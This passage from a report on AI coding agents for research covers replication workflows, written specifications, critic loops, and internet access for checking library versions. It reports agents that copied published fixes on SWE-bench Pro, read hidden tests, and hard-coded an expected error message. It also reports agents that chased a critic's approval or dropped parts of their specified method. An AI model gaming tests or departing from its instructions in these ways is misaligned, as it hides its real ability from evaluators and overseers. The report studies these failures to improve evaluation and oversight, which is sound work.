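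The idea is sensible, but they report no test of it. AS-1 succeeded, but it was a much easier project. The separation also existed only as instructions in the agent's planning files, and Claude Code had ignored the instructions in those files on how to use Modal.

The pause would also have to happen more than once. Claude Code removed the tree search from WM-1 after a run had failed, so a single check before the first run would not have caught the removal.

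#### Paper-replication: linking every claim to a run

Paper-replication is a skill, meaning a set of instructions and small programs that a coding agent can load for a particular kind of task. It is the workflow in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* that makes agents disclose what they couldn't reproduce. It works like this:

1. The agent lists the paper's claims as targets and writes down how it understands the method. If the paper leaves something out, the agent records its assumption and how it will test it.
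2. It works on one target at a time. A recorder saves the command, output and errors of every run, including the failed ones.
3. The agent links each result to the code, settings and random seed that produced it, and to the passages in the paper that justify the implementation.
4. It compares the result with the paper's claim, using a rule that it wrote down beforehand.
5. A script checks these records. The agent can finish only when every target has passed and appears in the final report.

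The records stay in files, so the agent doesn't have to remember what it has finished. If a long session ends early, a new one can continue from the same target.

The developers tested the skill on four papers, with three runs each, using Codex with GPT-5.4. The runs took between 1.2 and 13 hours. All 158 targets passed, but the agent chose the targets and the rules for judging them, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. On one paper, the agent listed 8 targets in two runs and 25 in the third. On another, the three runs used the same type of rule for only 5 of 11 claims.

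The developers then checked 39 numerical results against their own fixed error limits, which were based on the accuracy reported in the papers. All but two were within the limits. Those two had errors of 4.8%, where the limit was 1%, and 16.4%, where the limit was 10%. The agent had accepted both under its own rules.

They didn't run the same agent without the skill, so we can't tell how much it helped. Two of the papers are about physics-informed neural networks and a third is about SINDy, a technique for finding equations in data. These are well-known methods, and GPT-5.4 had probably seen code for them in training.

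In WM-1, the skill would have required Claude Code to name the passages that justified its actor-critic method, which would have made the switch harder to overlook. But the script can only check that this record exists and is consistent with the files, not whether the justification is good.

#### ReproAgent: a written contract

ReproAgent, the system by Hu and colleagues that turns a paper into a list of requirements, treats that list as a contract for the whole project. One of their examples is a requirement to implement elastic weight consolidation, which helps a trained model keep old skills while it learns new ones. The paper gives the loss as

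L = L_RL + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, θᵢ is a model parameter and θᵢ* is its value before the new training. Fᵢ measures how important that parameter was for the old skills, so the loss penalizes changes to important parameters more. The contract divides this into three tasks: calculate F from the original model, add the penalty to the loss, and set λ to 10,000 by default. A reviewer can check each one in the code.

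When a check fails, ReproAgent writes a repair ticket. The ticket lists the failed requirements, the files to change, the edits to make, and the requirements that already pass, which the repair must not break. A ticket for WM-1 could have specified a faster planner and listed the tree search as protected. Repairs stop after a fixed number of rounds, and any requirement that still fails stays on record as a failure.

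ReproAgent also searches related repositories for details that papers often omit, such as file layouts and training conventions. With Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 39.7 on the code-only version of PaperBench, compared with 30.5 for AiScientist, the next-best scaffold using that model. Removing the requirements lowered the score by 14.1 points, and removing the related code lowered it by 18.1. On one paper, the version without requirements still produced a runnable framework but left out several baselines and experiments that the paper named.

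This is the most direct evidence that a written specification keeps iterating agents faithful, although Hu and colleagues built the system they tested and ran each version only once per paper. They also removed the list and the review that uses it at the same time, so the gain could come from planning with the list, from checking against it in every round, or from both.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReproAgent practically tied with DeepCode, and each system scored higher on 10 of the 20 papers. A contract may matter less when the model is stronger, but DeepCode has other features that could explain the tie.

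ReproAgent finalizes its contract before it writes any code. That suits a published paper, whose method won't change, but is riskier for a new idea. The plan for WM-2 wrongly called for training on a fixed set of images, and a strict contract would have made the agent follow that plan. A researcher would need a way to amend the contract, preferably one that the agent can't use by itself.

#### Agon: producers and critics

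*AGON* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) pairs each agent that produces something with a critic that tries to find fault with it. The critic runs on a different model where possible and starts with a fresh context, so it doesn't carry over the producer's reasons for taking a shortcut.

For experiments, an agent called the scientist plans the next runs, and a coder writes and runs the code. An auditor then checks the plan, code and results before the work returns to the scientist. When the scientist judges the experiment finished, a separate reviewer looks for unsupported claims, missing comparisons and drift. If the reviewer finds problems, the cycle starts again. Sun and colleagues say a good project often needs hundreds of these cycles.

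In the Lossfunk system, an evaluator also noticed that the tree search was missing, but only after the experiment was over. Agon's auditor could object while there was still time to restore it.

From their experience with the system, Sun and colleagues sorted 22 kinds of failure by what it takes to fix them. Execution failures come out as the easiest group. Six of the eight need only a better prompt, a critic loop or a standing rule from a human, while all four failures of perception need a person to keep watching. The failures in this report are spread across the table:

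| Failure, as Sun and colleagues name it | Group | What fixes it, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation drift | Execution | A loop with a critic |
| Training-memory inertia | Execution | A standing rule from a human |
| Plausible false attribution | Perception | A human who keeps watching |

If the developers are right, critics can keep an agent close to its specification but can't be relied on to find the true cause of an error. The Hanabi agent's mistake about the import is probably closest to plausible false attribution. However, the table records the developers' own judgement and doesn't include failure rates.

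Agents can also optimize for a critic's approval rather than the quality of the work. When Sun and colleagues had one agent write papers and others review them, a draft earned high scores from reviewers built on several companies' models, even though people immediately found its abstract absurd. They added auditors to pull the text back towards normal scientific writing. An agent that revises its code until a critic approves could fail similarly, particularly if the critic reads the agent's explanations more closely than its code.

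## The argument for internet access

A critic can catch an agent that departs from its plan, but it may miss an outdated library call if its own training data is just as old. Trehan and Chopra concluded that agents writing low-level code need "access to the internet and ability to fetch the most-recent information" and should not depend on what another model wrote earlier in the project.

In their system, the planning modules searched the web through an OpenAI model, and what they found could reach the coding agent only through the plan. Two models might have reworded it by then, and neither had access to the errors the code would later produce.

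That is a good reason to let the coding agent look things up. But access only helps if the agent lacks a fact it needs, searches for it, finds the right page and relies on that page rather than its memory. Access also mustn't let the agent copy an answer it was supposed to work out.

### Are the facts missing from memory?

Models can't know about changes made after their training data ended, but they also make mistakes with versions that they have probably seen.

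*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah et al., 2025) contains 328 Python problems about changes in 26 libraries. Each problem specifies a library version, and hidden tests run the model's code in that version. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training. One problem asks for a plot in version 0.13.0 of Seaborn, a charting library. GPT-4o mini used the parameter `bw`, but that version uses `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

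Without tools, the best model, OpenAI's o1, solved 51.2% of the problems. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved between 48% and 50%. These models had probably read about the right version but couldn't reliably tell it apart from other versions. This fits what Cipollone and colleagues found for PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy.

A page about the right library version would help whether the model lacks a fact or confuses it with others. However, a model that recalls the wrong version can produce an answer without searching, so it may be less likely to look for that page.

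### Will the agent look?

In the Hanabi attempt, the coding agent skipped the search that its instructions called for. Trehan and Chopra don't say which search tool it had. If it had a working one, the problem wasn't a lack of access; otherwise, it should have reported that it couldn't follow the instruction.

Cipollone and colleagues point out that an agent has even less reason to search when code with an outdated call still runs and passes automatic checks.

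Agents do search when they have an obvious problem to solve. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, of how Claude Opus 4.8 fixed software bugs. It reports that the model found the published fix online in 57% of its runs. An agent has something specific to search for when it is given a bug report, but not when it confidently remembers a function name.

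This suggests that lookups should be a fixed step in the agent's work, at least for libraries that change often. If the agent decides for itself when to look things up, it will tend not to search when it is wrong without knowing it.

### Will it find the right page?

Misra and colleagues describe a coding assistant, Zencoder, that searched repeatedly and still failed. It had to calculate I₀(x), the modified Bessel function of order zero, using PyTorch's built-in function if version 1.10 had one and another library if it didn't.

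The assistant searched the web at least three times but couldn't establish whether PyTorch 1.10 included the function. It then wrote its own. For large values of x, it used the approximation

I₀(x) ≈ eˣ / √(2πx)

At x = 20, this is off by about 0.6%. The hidden test allowed an error of only about 0.001%, so the program failed.

PyTorch 1.10 does include the function, as torch.special.i0. Anyone with that version installed could have checked this in seconds by calling it. SciPy has the function too, so the assistant could have used that and avoided the question.

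This is only one case, but search didn't help agents much in Misra and colleagues' larger tests either. Each agent had one of three search tools. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 44% to 47% of the problems, depending on the tool, compared with 45% without tools. GPT-4o fell from 49% without tools to between 24% and 34% with them. The search results may not have caused this drop, because the agents worked in several steps while the models without tools answered in a single reply.

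Most of the agents did better when they could run code as well as search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, went from 40–44% with search alone to 51–55% with both.

Misra and colleagues also tested ready-made coding assistants, all of which had internet access and could run commands. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48.8% of the problems, the same as the model without tools. Goose, another coding agent, solved 55.5% with GPT-4.1, compared with 48.5% for GPT-4.1 alone. These scores don't show how often the assistants searched the internet.

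In another test, the researchers collected 536 pages of documentation for the benchmark's problems and used an automatic search to give the model the three pages that best matched each problem. They also tried giving models no documentation but letting them see the error from one failed test and try again.

| Model | No help | With documentation | With the error from a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
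| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |

Documentation helped every model in the table, but error messages helped more. The comparison somewhat favours error messages, because the researchers wrote each visible test to check the exact behaviour that had changed, and an agent working on research code rarely has a test like that. The documentation search's published scores also imply that it missed between a quarter and half of the relevant pages, even in a collection this small.

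All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Opus 4.8 found published fixes, which suggests that newer agents search better, but a fix for a known bug may be easier to find than an answer about a specific version of a library.

### Will it follow the page over its memory?

A context-memory conflict occurs when a model's prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, a model trained on thousands of programs that use Seaborn's older bw parameter may still write bw even if its prompt contains the current documentation, which lists bw_adjust.

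Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested how well models handle these conflicts. They collected 270 changes that Python libraries made after December 2023. Of these, 128 modified an existing function, 97 added a new one and 45 deprecated a function in favour of another. They then asked 11 models, whose training data ended in 2023, to write a short program demonstrating each change.

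In one condition, the models received only a short notice describing the change. In another, they also received the function's full documentation. A further condition added instructions to reason before writing the code and then review it for outdated functions, missing parameters and invented arguments.

#### What the percentages measure

Ashik and colleagues report two scores. The adoption rate is the share of programs that GPT-5 mini judged to have used the change at least partly. The executable rate is the share of those programs that ran in the new version of the library. Because the executable rate leaves out programs that ignored the change, it is higher than the share of all programs that succeeded.

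Each condition produced 2,970 programs (270 changes × 11 models). Adding up the published counts gives the overall success rate in the last column.

| What the models received | Adopted the change | Ran, out of those that adopted it | Adopted the change and ran, out of all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 74.6% | 42.6% | 34% (1,001) |
| Notice and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% | 58% (1,712) |
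| The same, plus reasoning and self-review | about 95% | about 74% | 67% (1,994) |

The first two percentages in each row are averages across models and types of change, so multiplying them doesn't give exactly the last one.

Ashik and colleagues say that reasoning and self-review improved the executable rate by 11.33%. This is a relative increase. In percentage points, the rate rose by about 7.5, from 66.4% to 73.9%:

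(73.9 − 66.4) / 66.4 ≈ 0.113

Most of this gain came from the self-review. It helped most with modified and new functions, and very little with deprecated ones.

#### How much of the failure comes from memory

A third of the programs failed even with documentation and self-review, but models following their training data instead of the documentation explains only part of this. Most of the failures, 781, were programs that adopted the change but didn't run. Nearly half of these had problems unrelated to the change, such as syntax errors. Another 27% used the wrong parameters, which the models may sometimes have remembered from the older version.

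Only 195 programs ignored the change or failed to adopt it properly. The model used just the old function in 32 of them, mixed old and new calls in 24, and left out what the notice required in another 82. Even these models usually followed the page, but they often couldn't turn it into working code.

In one of the omissions, GPT-4o mini had the documentation for unique_values, a function that NumPy introduced in version 2.0. It called the older np.unique instead and used "unique_values" as a variable name. Because np.unique still exists, the program doesn't produce an error that would send an agent back to the documentation.

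Modified functions were the hardest. With documentation, 58.2% of the programs that adopted these changes ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a familiar function with one changed parameter creates a stronger conflict than a new function does. This is plausible, because a model may have no competing memory of a new function. It also means many of the 97 additions don't test a conflict.

These results probably underestimate current agents. The models tested were CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, small versions of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o mini, and they couldn't run their programs and correct them.

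In another way, though, the test was easier than Trehan and Chopra's project, because the prompt named the function to use and the models never had to deal with an unrelated error. Trehan and Chopra's agent also had documentation, but after an error it often went back to the version it remembered. To test this in a current agent, researchers could give it the right documentation, cause an error elsewhere in the program and see whether it keeps the new call. Cipollone and colleagues leave it to future work to test complete agents that can retrieve information.

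### What if the answer is online too?

An agent that can read current documentation on the web can often also read a published solution, which can invalidate a test of its ability.

SWE-bench Pro, one of the benchmarks in Cursor's audit, uses bugs that developers have already fixed in public projects. Jain had an AI auditor examine 731 runs by Opus 4.8 on its highest effort setting. The auditor saw each problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the agent passed.

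Opus 4.8 found the fix online in 57% of runs and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9% of runs, it searched the project's version history, which was on the test machine and included the later change that fixed the bug. Of the successful runs, 63% relied on a retrieved fix.

Some agents found even more direct help. One came across a copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and the correct solution. Another got hold of the hidden tests and hard-coded the error message those tests checked for.

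Jain then reran the benchmark under stricter conditions. Before each run, the new setup deleted the project's history and blocked internet access except to approved package registries, the websites that distribute libraries.

| Model | Usual setup | Stricter setup | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, which is consistent with Jain's claim that newer models use these shortcuts more. But the GPT models generally had smaller gaps and didn't show the same increase.

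Opus 4.8 could evidently have fixed many of the bugs without copying. If 63% of its successes relied on a retrieved fix, those successes make up about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1), but its score fell by only 14 points under the stricter setup. Some of that drop may also come from losing legitimate help, because the stricter setup blocked ordinary documentation along with the solutions.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a coding agent and develops Composer 2.5, which competes with the other models in the audit. Jain also recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own. But Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, so the results are not favorable to Cursor.

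The exact rates depend on the setup. Agents tried to find existing fixes more often when prompted to keep working without stopping. SWE-bench's developers also removed the later history from their test environments after Cursor downloaded its copies.

### When is it cheating to use an author's code?

A programmer would be glad to learn that somebody had already fixed a bug in their program. Copying the fix is cheating on SWE-bench Pro because the score is supposed to measure whether the agent can work it out. In research, too, whether copying is cheating depends on what the result is meant to show.

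| Purpose | Should the agent use the author's code? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running a published baseline | Usually | The researcher can check it against known results |
| Building a new method on an old one | Yes, with credit | The old method isn't what the experiment is testing |
| Testing whether a paper describes its method fully | Not until the agent has finished its own version | The code may supply details that the paper leaves out |
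| Measuring an agent's programming ability | Only if the test allows it | The score could otherwise reflect copying |

By this standard, copying the original Dreamer code would have improved WM-2, provided the agent could get it running.

The author's code can also contain mistakes. If the code differs from the paper, an agent that copies it may reproduce the published score without implementing the published method. The agent should therefore record which files it used and where they differ from the paper.

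A truly new idea has no finished implementation to copy, so this kind of leak matters less. But Trehan and Chopra warn that models can slightly reword existing research and present it as new. Internet access could help an agent discover that someone has already tried its idea, but it could also make that work easier to copy.

#### Reading other projects for ideas

SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, describes a case where reading other people's code was clearly part of the job. It asked Claude Code to make llama.cpp, a program for running language models, run faster on ordinary processors.

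At first the agent worked only from the code it was changing, and its changes made almost no difference. It then read papers and studied competing projects, along with llama.cpp's own GPU code. The GPU code combined two calculations that the CPU code still did separately, so the agent wrote a combined version for CPUs too. The idea wasn't original, but that didn't matter because the goal was a faster program.

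The agent kept changes from five of more than 30 experiments. SkyPilot reports that these made text generation 15% faster on an Intel processor. But the original program generated 41 ± 19 tokens per second and the new one 48 ± 0.6, so the variation in the original measurements was larger than the improvement. Prompt processing, whose speed varied much less, became only 1.2% faster.

It is also unclear how much the reading contributed. The agent's first experiments had already shown that it should focus on memory use instead of arithmetic. Since the code for graphics processors was part of llama.cpp, the agent could have found that idea without the internet. SkyPilot, which uses the project to promote its software, didn't run a comparison in which the agent kept experimenting without the reading.

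### Narrower kinds of access

Full internet access creates risks beyond copied answers. In 2026, some agents that had it acted outside their assigned tasks. An agent can solve many library problems with much less access.

| Option | What the agent can learn | What it may miss | Could it find a published answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet | Current documentation, discussions and other people's code | Pages that its search doesn't find | Yes, easily |
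| Saved documentation | How to use a particular version | Changes and problems reported since someone saved it | Only if the saved pages contain it |
| Package mirror, a controlled copy of a registry | Which versions exist and whether they install | Why one library is better than another | Sometimes, in a later release |
| Installed packages | Which functions exist and what parameters they list | Other libraries, and how to use a function well | Sometimes, if the installed version already has the fix |

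#### Installed packages

An agent can list the functions and parameters of the libraries on its machine, as Cipollone and colleagues did to build their benchmark. This would have answered Zencoder's question about PyTorch 1.10.

The installed package can also be more complete than its documentation. PyTorch has had torch.Size since its earliest releases, but the official documentation didn't include it until version 2.4, in July 2024. But some Python functions accept parameters that their signatures don't list, so the agent may need both the package and its documentation.

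An installed program can also reveal information about a benchmark. In one of Jain's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The installed copy of jq was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and started looking for the solution.

#### Package mirrors and saved documentation

The stricter setup in Cursor's audit worked much like a package mirror, since agents could still download libraries from approved registries. A mirror lets an agent try another version when one won't install. If the mirror includes release dates, the agent can also see when a library hasn't had a new version for years and may be abandoned.

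Saved documentation works best when someone has already chosen the library and version. It also gives every run the same information, so changes to a web page can't affect the result. *GitChameleon 2.0* includes 536 pages of saved documentation, which raised GPT-4.1's score by 10 points. But someone has to update the collection when the project moves to a new version, or the agent will follow outdated pages.

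#### Which option fits which failure

The agent could have checked the installed Modal package to see whether the outdated command still existed. If Modal had kept the command but advised against using it, the agent would probably have needed the documentation. Trehan and Chopra had already given the agent updated documentation, so better access alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

To find a replacement for the unmaintained Hanabi library, an agent may need the open web, or advice from someone who knows the field.

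If the agent doesn't check how a library currently works, the scaffold can do so automatically. Ashik and colleagues recommend that coding tools add current documentation to the prompt whenever a task uses a library. A scaffold could also compare every function call with the installed package before running the code. This would catch many removed functions and renamed parameters, but not the np.unique problem in the NumPy example, because that function still exists.

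A researcher could also vary the agent's access during a project. The agent could use the open web while it chooses libraries and baselines, and save the pages it relies on. For the final experiments, it could work with only those pages and a fixed set of packages. If something breaks and the saved pages don't explain why, the agent can ask the researcher to reopen access, and the researcher can then also check the agent's diagnosis of the error.
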